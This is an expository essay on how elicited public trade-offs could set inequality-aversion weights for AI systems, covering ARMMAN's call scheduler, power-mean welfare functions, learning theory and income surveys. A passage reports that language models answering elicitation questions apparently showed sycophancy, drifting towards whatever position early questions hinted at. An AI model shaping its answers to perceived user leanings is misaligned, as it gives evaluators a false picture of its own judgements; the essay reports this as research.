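# Asking the Public How to Weigh One Person's Gain Against Another's Loss: Elicited Trade-offs as Value Weights for AI

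## What a value weight is and where an AI system needs one

A value weight is a number that sets how much a unit of gain to one person counts relative to a unit of gain to another. Health economists call it an equity weight, and other economists call it a welfare weight. Anyone who chooses between helping one person and helping another uses such weights, at least implicitly, and so does an AI system that ranks patients or allocates a scarce service. One proposal is to take the weights from the public. Researchers ask people hypothetical questions in which helping a worse-off person lowers the total benefit, then use the answers to estimate how much total benefit people would give up for a more equal result.

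A telephone service for mothers in India shows where an AI system needs a value weight. The nonprofit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening after a while, so health workers phone some of them to encourage them to continue. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) uses records from 2021, when 2,127 mothers in Mumbai were eligible for a call. Staff made 71 calls a week, so calling one mother meant not calling another. An algorithm chose whom to call. Its reward was 1 for each mother who had listened that week and 0 for each who had not, and it searched for the schedule of calls with the highest total reward over time.

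This kind of scheduling works by its own measure. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, which ARMMAN put into service in April 2022 and which has benefited more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI keeps the reward of 1 or 0, with a 1 for each mother who listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in the week. In a randomised trial with 9,000 mothers, the best version of the scheduler cut the cumulative fall in listening by 31% compared with a group that received no calls.

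When Jain and colleagues interviewed ARMMAN's staff, they learned that the algorithm was giving similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. ARMMAN scores that risk with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. The reward includes none of these factors, so a week of listening by a low-risk mother counts exactly as much as a week of listening by a high-risk mother. This is a value weight of 1 to 1, which means that each unit of gain counts the same, whoever gets it. Mothers may still be treated differently, because the calls go wherever they raise listening most.

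### The weight inside a plain average

The scheduler maximises what economists call a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's levels of wellbeing, health or income into one score so that outcomes can be ranked from worst to best. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that most learning systems used on people already contain one. They write welfare as the average, over the population, of w × u, where u is what a person gets out of the system's policy and w is the weight on that person. A classifier trained to be right as often as possible maximises the same formula, with u equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and w equal to 1 for everybody. Training for accuracy therefore includes a view about how to share out correct predictions, even though accuracy looks neutral.

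Their example is a school that has money for extra tuition and trains a model to pick which students should get it to help them pass an exit exam. The most accurate model produces the most passes, but the calculation does not include which students pass or how much passing matters to each of them. In welfare economics, the weights come from a "social planner", a real or imagined body that represents society's preferences. Rosenfeld and Xu concede that critics have long objected to this approach, arguing among other things that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. The objection is serious, but it is not a reason to prefer the plain average, because a designer who averages benefits across people has already compared them.

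Language models raise the same issue, but their weights are harder to identify than the weight in a plain average, which the designer can read off the formula. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, the developer pools the comparisons, and training pushes the model towards the kind of response that people preferred. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that once a system's decisions affect several people, aligning it means reconciling their preferences, and that pooled feedback largely sidesteps this problem. On one reading, the method should learn a reward that adds up all users' utilities, the target used in *The Sign Estimator* (2025). That would again be a weight of 1 to 1. But training may miss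 this target, and Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several studies in which it produced undesirable results such as less weight for minority groups. If the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences", in the words of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how language models allocate resources when they make the decisions themselves. They had 20 models hand out tasks to twelve smaller models over roughly a hundred rounds, with more tasks standing for more welfare. Most of the models put total output ahead of equality. Capping the length of their reasoning pushed them further that way, while threats or temptations in the prompt pushed them towards equality. Shi and colleagues call the default "utilitarian",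 but the label fits only loosely, because the models gave up equality without getting the full return for it. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly even spread of tasks, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 for random assignment. Yet the most efficient model achieved little more than half the return of a simple rule that picks among the strongest performers. These are 2025 models in a simulation, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that the allocations implied a weight nobody had chosen, and that this weight shifted when the prompt's wording changed.

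### One number for aversion to inequality

A designer who wants something other than equal weights could set one for each person or group. Surveys mostly aim at something more economical, a single number from which all the weights follow. The usual formula is the isoelastic social welfare function. If U is a person's level of wellbeing, health or income, the score is the sum over everyone of

U^(1−α) / (1−α)

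and the weight on a small gain to a person at level U is U^(−α). The inequality-aversion parameter α fixes how fast the weight falls as people become better off. At α = 0 the score is the plain sum and every weight is 1. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm of U takes its place; adding up logarithms puts outcomes in the same order as multiplying the levels together, so this case is the product of utilities. As α grows very large, only the position of the worst-off person matters.

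The same family can also be written as a power mean, which is easier to interpret. The power mean raises each person's level to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root of that average. With p = 1−α, it ranks outcomes exactly as the isoelastic sum does, but its value stays on the original scale. That value is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the unequal outcome.

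Take two people, one at 2 and one at 9 on a 0–10 scale of wellbeing:

| α | p | Rule | Weight on the person at 2, relative to the person at 9 | Equal level that is just as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | plain sum | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | in between | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0 | product | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | −1 | harmonic mean | 20 | 3.3 |
| very large | towards −∞ | worst-off only | no upper limit | 2 |

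The weights in the fourth column are (9/2)^α. The last column shows how much of the average an evaluator would give up for equality. An evaluator with α = 0.48 would accept both people at 4.9 instead of an average of 5.5, a loss of about 0.6 points per person.

The parameter can change what an everyday system does. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a chatbot that has to guess what a user leaves unsaid. Its guesses suit users with common tastes but not those with unusual ones. Asking questions would help the second group but take up every user's time. In the model, a planner who is more averse to inequality has the chatbot ask more questions.

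At any α above zero, the formula gives infinite weight to a person at exactly 0, which is a practical problem on a 0–10 scale because some people do answer 0. The formula also assumes that aversion to inequality is the same at every level of prosperity, so doubling everyone's U never changes which of two outcomes is better. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a theoretical paper on triage and similar choices, drops that assumption. In one version of its model, an unequal outcome can be better than an equal one when everyone is badly off, but worse when everyone's level is ten times higher. If people think this way, a survey about poor patients gives the wrong α for rich ones.

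Many learning systems minimise errors instead of adding up benefits, so losses need a separate measure. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives a counterpart to welfare for losses and calls it malfare. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains that aversion to inequality means p below 1 for benefits but above 1 for losses, where a high exponent pulls the mean towards the largest loss. The same two people fall short of 10 by 8 and 1. At p = 2, a small reduction in the larger shortfall counts eight times as much as an equal reduction in the smaller.

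Cousins also shows that minimising malfare is in general not the same as maximising welfare with the sign reversed, except at the two extremes of the plain sum and the worst-off person. For example, suppose two people have benefit levels of 8 and 9. These levels are nearly equal, so α = 1 gives a weight ratio of only 1.1. But their shortfalls from 10 are 2 and 1, and p = 2 gives a ratio of 2. A survey about gains therefore does not provide the exponent for a system that minimises losses.

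### Three reasons for the same answer

One reason ARMMAN's staff gave for wanting more calls for high-risk mothers was that low-risk mothers have other resources to fall back on and gain less from a call. That is a claim about the size of the gain, so someone who weighs all gains equally could agree with it. Answers to trade-off questions are ambiguous in the same way, because at least three different attitudes can produce the same answer.

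Suppose a respondent would take 10 dollars from a rich person even if only 5 reached a poor one. She may do so only because she thinks 5 dollars add more to the poor person's wellbeing than 10 add to the rich person's. In that case she wants the largest total wellbeing, however it is distributed. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, total wellbeing is the sum of log incomes, which is the α = 1 rule applied to income.

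Dislike of risk affects the answer when the question puts the respondent behind a veil of ignorance, where she chooses for a group without knowing which place in it she will have. An unequal society is then a gamble for her, and she may choose the equal one for the same reason people buy insurance. Economists use the same power formula to describe attitudes to risk, so we can't tell from the formula whether dislike of risk is affecting her answer. Dislike of inequality itself is only what remains after these two influences are removed, which is a preference for the more equal outcome among people whose wellbeing she knows and whose places she will not share.

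An α measured over income also combines two things, the curve from income to wellbeing and the respondent's dislike of inequality in wellbeing. If wellbeing rises with the square root of income and she has an α of 0.5 over wellbeing, her answers about money will show an α of 0.75. The curve contributes 0.5, and her dislike of inequality adds half of the remaining 0.5. A designer who applies the 0.75 from an income survey to life-satisfaction scores therefore counts the curve twice. Whether survey answers can separate the two parts is a theoretical question.

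The attitude behind the answers also affects whether α should be above zero at all. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify their weighted sums with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that if society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Those utilities already reflect each person's attitude to risk. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but it rules out curving the utilities further before adding them, so anyone who dislikes inequality itself has to reject one of its premises.

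### Whose answers set the weights

Value learning means using people's answers, choices or feedback to infer what an AI system should aim for. Training on human feedback is one form of it. Jain and colleagues used another, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a set of decisions. A manager of the call service looked at who had been getting calls and gave an instruction to move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3. Software turned the instruction into sample schedules and fitted new rewards to them. In simulations of the next ten weeks, high-risk mothers received more calls and listened more, while lower-risk mothers received fewer calls.

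When the researchers set the rewards by hand, giving low-risk mothers a flat 0.3 whether or not they listened, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of ever getting a call, compared with 7 under the learned rewards. This was a what-if analysis, and ARMMAN had not put any of it into use.

The weights had now passed from the programmers to a manager, and neither had to bear the consequences. An evaluator is the person whose answers set the value weights, and any such system could have a different one. The evaluator may be the designer, as in *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training AI assistants. *GTAlign* scores an exchange by the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's. This is the α = 1 rule, which its developers chose for its mathematical properties. The evaluator may also be an expert like the call manager, who knows the service and its clients, or the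 general public, most of whom will never need a call. Or it may be the affected public, the people who bear the consequences of the system's decisions. Here they are the mothers, including those who would lose a call to somebody else.

The affected public knows best what a gain is worth, but it has a reason to distort its answers. Rosenfeld and Xu warn that people who compete for something scarce tend to overstate how much they need it. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, nevertheless argue for asking participants how much they mind inequality, rather than leaving designers to set the objective alone, as is normal. In their mathematical model, the share of total benefit lost grows at most in proportion to the participants' aversion to inequality, regardless of how many participants there are. The worst-hit person's loss, however,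 can grow with the size of the group.

A designer's α is a constant in the code, but an α drawn from the public's answers can change when the same people are asked again or asked differently. The system doesn't need exactly the same α each time, only values that lead to the same decisions. If a system can give either a small gain to the person at 2 or a gain three times as large to the person at 9, the choice flips at an α of about 0.73. Respondents whose answers give an α of 0.48 one month and 1 the next would therefore reverse the decision. If the better-off person's gain is only one and a half times as large, the choice flips at about 0.27, and both surveys send the help to the person at 2.

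## What trade-off answers can reveal in theory

A single answer to a trade-off question fits many values of α. A respondent who helps the person at 9 rather than the person at 2 when the gain would be three times as large has an α below 0.73. If she switches to the person at 2 when the better-off person's gain is only one and a half times as large, her α is above 0.27. Together, these answers place α between 0.27 and 0.73, and more questions testing values in that range would narrow it.

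The inference works only if 2 and 9 mean the same thing for both people, if her judgements follow the isoelastic formula, and if she answered by those judgements rather than by guessing. Her answers confirm very little of this, because three of the four possible pairs give a range for α however she arrived at them. Her answers contradict the formula only if she helps the person at 2 when that means a larger loss for the person at 9, but helps the person at 9 when that loss would be smaller.

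*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), a survey study, explicitly assumes that life satisfaction is cardinal, meaning that the size of a difference carries information, and comparable between people, as income is. It also assumes symmetry, meaning that only a person's level counts, not who the person is. Respondents judged how much an extra point is worth to society when it goes to someone at each of seven levels, from 3 to 9. Under the isoelastic formula, the logarithm of that worth plotted against the logarithm of the level is a straight line with slope −α. Someone who values a point at level 3 twice as much as a point at level 9 has an α of about 0.63. The seven judgements can also be used to check the formula, since a respondent whose line bends is not following it.

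### What has to be comparable

Numbers for wellbeing are partly arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) use a 1980 result by the economist Kevin Roberts to set out which welfare functions remain possible under each assumption about what we can compare between people. The function must handle any pattern of utilities, follow unanimous preferences, treat everyone alike and rank two outcomes without regard to a third. Its ranking must also stay the same when the utilities are renumbered, provided the new numbers preserve every comparison that the assumption allows.

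| What we can compare between people | A statement that then makes sense | Rules that remain | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | none | – |
| levels only | "Ann is better off than Ben" | worst-off only, or best-off only | −∞ or ∞ |
| gains and losses only | "Ann gains twice as much as Ben" | plain sum | 1 |
| levels, gains and losses | both of the above | worst-off only, best-off only, or plain sum | −∞, ∞ or 1 |
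| ratios of levels | "Ann is twice as well off as Ben" | the whole power-mean family | any |

The first row is Arrow's impossibility theorem. The conditions allow a rule that judges outcomes by the best-off person's position, because none of them requires a dislike of inequality.

An α such as 0.48 or 1 therefore has a meaning only in the last row, where the scale has a true zero. Income and years of life have a true zero, but life satisfaction may not. Without one, renumbering the scale can reverse the ranking under the α = 1 rule, which multiplies people's levels. On a scale from 0 to 10, the product is 18 with one person at 2 and the other at 9, and 18.5 with both at 4.3, so the equal outcome ranks higher. If the same answers are numbered from 1 to 11, the products become 30 and 28.1, and the unequal outcome ranks higher, although nobody's life has changed. Renumbering also changes estimates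 of α. A respondent who finds 2 and 9 exactly as good as 4.24 for both has an α of 1 on the first numbering and about 1.24 on the second.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer say the power-mean result needs "additional small technical assumptions", but these exclude more than "small" suggests. For example, they exclude a rule that averages the mean level and the worst-off person's level. This rule meets all the conditions listed above, ranks outcomes the same way on both numberings, and is moderately averse to inequality, but it is not in the table because it is not a power mean. A researcher who doubts that life satisfaction has a true zero could therefore still measure aversion to inequality, using a different formula and parameter.

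The feedback that developers use to train language models supplies much less information than any of this. Developers often pool people's comparisons and fit one reward score to each response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, this method ranks responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A slight preference and a strong one count the same, so the comparisons don't show how much anybody gains or loses. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the Borda count because the rule breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Its ranking of two responses can depend on which others are in the set, so adding near-copies of one response can change the outcome.

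### How many examples a learner needs

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) assume both the comparability and the power-mean form, and work out how many examples it takes to learn the rule. One of their motivating cases is the public health officials who opened and closed schools, restaurants and gyms during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each decision left some people better off and others worse off, and the officials may have been following a welfare function they never wrote down.

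They study two learning tasks. In one, the decision-maker scores outcomes, so the learner sees everyone's utilities and a number for how good the outcome is overall. In the other, the decision-maker only picks the better of two outcomes. Scores are far more informative. The power mean of any unequal set of utilities rises steadily with p, so a single exact score determines p. For example, if the decision-maker judges utilities of 2 and 9 for two people to be as good as 4.9 for each, p is about 0.52. A choice only rules out some values of p, and when many people are involved, the preferred outcome can switch back and forth several times as p rises.

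The number of examples also depends on whether the learner knows the fixed weights. A fixed weight is a multiplier on a particular person, whatever that person's level, and it comes on top of the weight that α produces. "Known" usually means that everyone has an equal say. For d people, the required number of examples grows as follows:

| What the decision-maker provides | Fixed weights known | Fixed weights unknown |
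|---|---|---|
| scores | does not grow with d | d log d |
| choices without errors | log d | d log d |
| choices with errors at a constant rate ρ | log d / (1−2ρ)² | d log d / (1−2ρ)² |
| choices with more errors in close calls | does not grow with d | d log d |

Going from 100 people to 10,000 doubles log d but multiplies d log d by 200. Learning unknown weights takes more data because the learner has to estimate roughly one more number for every person. Unknown weights can also be mistaken for aversion to inequality. Suppose an evaluator values a gain to Ann, who is at 2, 2.1 times as much as a gain to Ben, who is at 9. An α of 0.48 with equal weights would explain that, but so would an α of zero with a fixed weight on Ann 2.1 times Ben's. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to ask about cases where Ben is at 2.

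The table's third row covers mistakes that are equally likely in every comparison. An error rate of 10% raises the required number of examples by a factor of about 1.6, a rate of 25% by a factor of 4, and a rate of 40% by a factor of 25. At 50% the answers are random, so no number of examples is enough. The theorem assumes the error rate is known, but in practice a researcher would have to estimate it.

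Pardeshi and colleagues consider it more natural that people err mostly when two outcomes are close. They model the chance of choosing outcome A over outcome B as

1 / (1 + e^(−τ(log M_A − log M_B)))

where M is the power mean of each outcome and τ measures how reliable the evaluator is. With τ = 10, someone comparing outcomes worth 5.5 and 4.9 picks the better one 76% of the time. With τ = 1 she does so 53% of the time. The learner estimates τ from the data together with p. In the last row of the table the number of examples also rises with the largest τ that the learner allows for and with the spread of the utilities.

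These results describe how the need for data grows, but they are a poor guide to how large a survey should be. For error-free choices about two people with known weights, the theorem guarantees predictive accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best power mean's, with 95% confidence, only after about 1.6 million comparisons. No one would need that many to estimate a single exponent. The bound is so large because it must hold for every possible mix of questions, including very uninformative ones.

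Pardeshi and colleagues tested the learning in simulations, using data from a US nonprofit that passes donated food on to hundreds of recipient organisations. An earlier project had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued each possible recipient. Pardeshi and colleagues combined those utilities with a p and a set of weights they chose themselves, generated noisy scores and choices, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the p and the weights. With enough data and little noise, its predictions came close to those of the true rule. But when they set p to −1.62 and gave the algorithm only choices, its estimates of p varied a good deal. They suggest that changes in p affect predictions less when p is negative, and the estimates were indeed more consistent when p was +1.62. This is awkward for anyone who wants to measure aversion to inequality, because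 a negative p means an α above 1, while a p above 1 means a taste for inequality.

The guarantee covers predictions, so it does not determine p where different exponents predict the same choices. It also applies only to decisions drawn from the same pool as the examples. Pardeshi and colleagues hope that a learned rule could imitate a good decision-maker "in other domains", but the theorem does not support this, and an error in p that was harmless among the original decisions could matter there. Finally, the guarantee compares the learned rule only with the best power mean. If the officials followed another kind of rule, the learner would still return an exponent, and the guarantee would not limit how badly it fits. The simulations could not test this because a power mean generated all the judgements.

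The theory also takes everyone's utilities as given, but someone has to learn them by asking the people affected. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that one question per person is enough to estimate a population's total welfare, provided enough people answer. An inequality-averse rule is harder to apply because it also requires knowing how utilities vary from person to person. Halpern and colleagues likewise report that one comparison per person is not enough to determine which response is best under a more egalitarian objective, but that two can, under certain conditions, reveal the mix of types in the population.

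Suppose a chatbot's answer is both long and blunt. The length makes half of the chatbot's users worse off, and the bluntness makes half worse off. If these are the same users, half of all users lose twice and the other half lose nothing. If they are different users, everyone loses once. The total loss is the same in both cases, and asking each user about only one feature would show 50% worse off for each feature either way. Only asking the same users about both features can distinguish the two cases.

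### Searching for the exponent

Choosing examples at random wastes many questions, because in some pairs the same outcome is better at every p. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) choose each question based on the earlier answers, using an extended form of binary search in which every answer rules out part of the range where p could lie. Their method deals with losses, so p starts at 1 and rises with aversion to inequality.

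Here is one question of the kind it uses. Two groups of equal size each have a weight of one half. Under one plan each group loses 0.7, and under the other plan one group loses 1 and the other loses nothing. The power mean of two losses of 0.7 is 0.7 at any p. The power mean of 1 and 0 is

(½ × 1^p + ½ × 0^p)^(1/p) = 2^(−1/p)

The value of 2^(−1/p) is 0.5 at p = 1, so an evaluator who cares only about the total chooses the unequal plan. The value approaches 1 as p rises. An evaluator who chooses the equal loss must have 2^(−1/p) above 0.7, so her p is above about 1.94. She accepts a total loss of 1.4 instead of 1 to avoid putting the whole loss on one group.

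The next question can use an equal loss of 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and 1. If she accepts that as well, her p is above about 4.3. If she refuses, it is between 1.94 and 4.3, and a question with an equal loss of 0.775 would split that range at about 2.7.

These steps halve the range of equal losses rather than the range of p, because equal steps in p can change the acceptable equal loss by very different amounts. Moving from p = 1 to p = 2 raises it from 0.5 to 0.71, while moving from 101 to 102 raises it by less than 0.0001. Becquey and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two exponents by the largest difference between their power means over all possible outcomes. With two equal groups, this is the difference between the acceptable equal losses.

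Each question halves the remaining range, so coming within ε of the right rule takes about log₂(D/2ε) questions, where D is the distance between the two ends of the starting range. A thousandfold gain in precision therefore takes about ten more questions. For two equal groups and p anywhere from 1 to infinity, D is 0.5, so 12 questions determine the acceptable equal loss to within 0.0001. When there are very many equally weighted groups and p lies between two finite limits, a and b, the number of questions grows in proportion to log(log(b/a)/ε). Becquey and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate, so no other way of choosing the comparisons could do much better.

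The method assumes that the group weights are known, which avoids confusing Ann's fixed weight with the evaluator's α. It also assumes that every answer follows from the same p. If each answer had a one in ten chance of being wrong, all 12 would be right only 28% of the time, and a mistake on the first question can confine the rest of the search to a range that does not contain p. Real respondents contradict themselves, so a survey would have to repeat questions, which would make it longer.

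Becquey and colleagues tested the method on language models, not people. The models were GPT-4.1 (the version of 14 April 2025), Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E Instruct, all set to give their most likely answer. They ran 100 searches from p = 1, the plain sum of losses, and 100 from p = ∞, where only the largest loss counts, and varied the group weights between runs. With ε at 0.0001, a search took 10 questions or fewer on average and never more than 25.

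The result depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models ended up close to the plain sum when the search started there, and leaned more towards protecting the worst-hit group when the search started from the other end. Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to want. They suggest that the early questions may hint at a position, which later answers may then follow. To counter this, they propose asking some random dilemmas first. Llama 4 was also more egalitarian than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 in the same scenario.

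A halving search will arrive at some exponent even when the answers don't reflect a stable one, so quick convergence is weak evidence that a model has a consistent view of inequality. The test revealed this problem only because it started from both ends. A survey that asks respondents a fixed sequence of questions could have the same problem without anyone noticing. These models' answers can't show whether the starting point influences people as easily, which would have to be tested with people.

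### When one number is not enough

An evaluator who never contradicts herself may still have no single α. Pardeshi and colleagues defend the power means as the only functions that satisfy a set of reasonable axioms. One of these is scale invariance, which means that multiplying everyone's level by the same number never changes a ranking. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* splits this axiom in two and studies what follows from accepting only one half.

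- **Increasing inequality aversion:** if an unequal outcome is better than one with everybody at the same level c, it remains better when all levels in both outcomes shrink by the same factor.
- **Decreasing inequality aversion:** if an unequal outcome is better than one with everybody at c, it remains better when all levels in both outcomes grow by the same factor.

An evaluator who accepts both is back at scale invariance. One who accepts only the first can tolerate inequality in a crisis that she would reject in good times, which is how many hospital guidelines treat ventilators in a pandemic. The paper models this with a rule in which the priority for the worst-off depends on how well off society is overall. In its simplest version, utilities are chances of survival and welfare v is the solution of

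v = (1 − v) × mean + v × worst-off

so the worst-off person's share of the weight is the level of welfare itself. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 20% and 90%. The equation gives a v of 0.41, so the rule treats this outcome as equivalent to a 41% chance for both, and would give up about a quarter of the average for equality. If the chances are 2% and 9%, the equivalent is 5.3% for both, and the rule would give up only about 3%. A researcher fitting the isoelastic formula would find an α of about 1.1 from the first answer and about 0.15 from the second, although the evaluator has applied one rule throughout.

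The opposite pattern is just as easy to imagine, and the paper illustrates it with incomes. Someone may prefer two people earning 50,000 dollars each to one earning 95,000 and the other 25,000, because 25,000 is close to poverty. If all incomes were doubled, she may prefer 190,000 and 50,000 to 100,000 each, because nobody would be poor and equality would cost 40,000 dollars in total. No constant α fits both choices, because the first requires an α above about 0.88 and the second an α below it.

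Both patterns have precedents. When floodwater cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff evacuated patients who could walk first and the critically ill last. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest pupils. The same evaluator might endorse both, since the chance of survival was at stake in one crisis and schooling in the other. Even whether aversion rises or falls would then depend on what is at stake.

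The income example is a thought experiment, though the paper also cites survey evidence that aversion to inequality falls as income rises. A survey could test for such a change directly by asking each question twice, doubling every amount the second time, and counting the respondents who change their answer.

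## Surveys about income: costly transfers and imagined societies

Researchers who estimate α over income mostly ask one of two questions. In a leaky-bucket question, people say how much loss they would accept when money is transferred from a richer person to a poorer one. In an imagined-society question, they choose between two societies, one with a higher average income and the other with smaller income gaps. Imagined-society questions give estimates of α about ten times as high as leaky-bucket questions do, although the two would give the same α if people weighed incomes by the isoelastic formula.

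### Transfers with a leak

The economist Arthur Okun introduced the leaky bucket in 1975 as a metaphor for redistribution. A government carries money from rich people to poor people, but some leaks out on the way, for instance as administrative costs. The more leakage a person will tolerate, the more averse to inequality she is.

Suppose a tax takes £100 from someone on £60,000, and a respondent would accept this as long as at least £60 reaches someone on £20,000. At that point she values £60 for the poorer person as much as £100 for the richer one, so each pound to the poorer person counts 100/60, or 1.67, times as much. The isoelastic formula sets this ratio at (60,000/20,000)^α, which gives

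α = ln(100/60) / ln 3 ≈ 0.465

A respondent with an α of 1 would settle for £33 of the £100, and one with an α of 3 for £3.70.

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, asked students in Australia and Israel leaky-bucket questions and found much less aversion to inequality than economists usually assume. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, give the students' median α as between 0.1 and 0.2. In one version of the question, according to a reader's notes on the 1999 paper, a tax takes $1,000 from a person ten times as rich as the recipient. Someone with an α of 0.1 would want at least $790 of it to reach the recipient, and someone with an α of 0.2 would want at least $630.

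Amiel and colleagues also found that a formula based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, generally fitted the answers better. It weights people by their rank, regardless of how far apart they are. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objected that the design didn't let the students perceive inequality in the way that either formula measures it. If he is right, the study estimated a precise number for a rule that the students weren't using.

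### Choosing between societies

Some imagined-society questions ask the respondent to choose on behalf of a real or imaginary grandchild whose place in the society is unknown. This puts the respondent behind a veil of ignorance, but it also makes the choice a gamble. In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) tried to measure aversion to risk and aversion to inequality separately, using imagined societies and lotteries with Swedish students. Their median of between 2 and 3 measures risk aversion, though they point out that other researchers often treat this as inequality aversion. (Pirttilä and Uusitalo cite this median as between 1 and 2.) Most of the students would also give something up to live in a more equal society for its own sake.

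A grandparent may also choose the equal society solely because she doesn't want her grandchild to fall behind other people. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, found that people cared strongly about how an income compares with other people's.

Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2019), in *Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health*, removed the gamble. They asked people in Ontario which of two policies the government of a hypothetical country should adopt, and made clear that its citizens were identical except in income. The respondents had no place in this country. One policy always produced the distribution of household incomes that Canada had in 2010. The other raised the average by 10% but widened the gaps, by an amount that depended on the α the researchers wanted to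 test. These are the yearly incomes in two of the five versions:

| Policy | Poorest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More equal | $14,600 | $32,700 | $49,700 | $73,500 | $135,500 | $61,200 |
| Less equal, testing α = 1 | $12,200 | $30,700 | $49,700 | $75,500 | $168,500 | $67,320 |
| Less equal, testing α = 3 | $14,550 | $32,700 | $49,700 | $73,500 | $166,100 | $67,310 |

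A respondent who chooses the more equal policy has an α above the value tested, and a series of choices could narrow the range. But Hurley and colleagues used only each respondent's first answer, because earlier questions affected later ones, and that answer was to a single randomly chosen version. They could therefore find a range only for the group's median α, which lies where the majority switches to the less equal policy.

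Most of the 671 people who answered about income supported the more equal policy in every version. Support was 73% in the α = 1 version, 53% at 2.5 and 65% at 3. In the α = 3 version, the poorest fifth lose $50 a year, the richest fifth gain $30,600 and nobody else's income changes, yet about two-thirds of respondents rejected this trade. Hurley and colleagues put the median slightly above 3, but they tested nothing higher, so the answers show only that it is above 3, possibly well above.

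A model fitted to the choices gave a mean α of 3.27, and an alternative model gave 4.4. Taken literally, 3.27 means that people would give up 56% of average income to make all incomes equal. With an α of 0.2, they would give up about 5%. Only 12% of those invited took part. The sample was older than Ontario's population and mostly male, but reweighting by age and sex hardly changed the estimate.

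In *Specific Egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2024) put the grandchild question to about 2,000 people in England in 2016 and about 2,000 more in 2017. Incomes in one society ran from £20,000 to £100,000, averaging £60,000, while in one of the alternatives they ran from £30,000 to £70,000, averaging £50,000. The mean estimate was 1.50 in 2016 and 0.84 in 2017, when respondents also got a follow-up question.

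These numbers are on a different scale from the two sets of estimates, although they appear to fall between them. Costa-Font and Cowell's parameter, γ, is roughly the percentage of income a person would give up for a 1% fall in inequality. Someone who finds the two societies equally good has a γ of 0.36 but an α of about 2.7, assuming incomes are spread evenly over each range.

The means also depend on an arbitrary limit. Costa-Font and Cowell let γ run from −10 to 10 and assigned each respondent the midpoint of the range consistent with their answers. A person who preferred the £30,000–£70,000 society in the single-question survey was therefore assigned 5.18, halfway between 0.36 and 10, although the answer showed only that their γ was above 0.36. With a limit of 5, the value would have been 2.68. The follow-up question narrowed these ranges, which could have lowered the mean even if attitudes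 were the same.

### Both questions to the same people

Pirttilä and Uusitalo asked the same Finns both questions, which ruled out differences between studies' respondents as the reason for conflicting answers. In 2006 they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 people aged 18 to 75, and 45% replied.

The transfer question proposed higher taxes on everyone with a disposable income above 3,300 euros a month, to benefit people with less than 800 euros. It explained that high earners might work less and that administration would cost something, so only part of each 100 euros would reach the poor. The wage question described two possible results of national wage negotiations. In one, a low earner got 1,570 euros a month, a middle earner 2,340 and a high earner 3,480, which was close to the actual Finnish distribution. In the other, the middle wage was higher and the gaps were wider.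 Each respondent saw one version of each question, and both versions tested the same α:

| α tested | Reaches the poor from €100 | Support the transfer | Wages in the less equal society (low, middle, high) | Prefer the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 30% | €1,045, €2,580, €6,371 | 72% |
| 1 | €25 | 29% | €1,280, €2,580, €5,190 | 66% |
| 2 | €6 | 23% | €1,460, €2,580, €4,560 | 61% |
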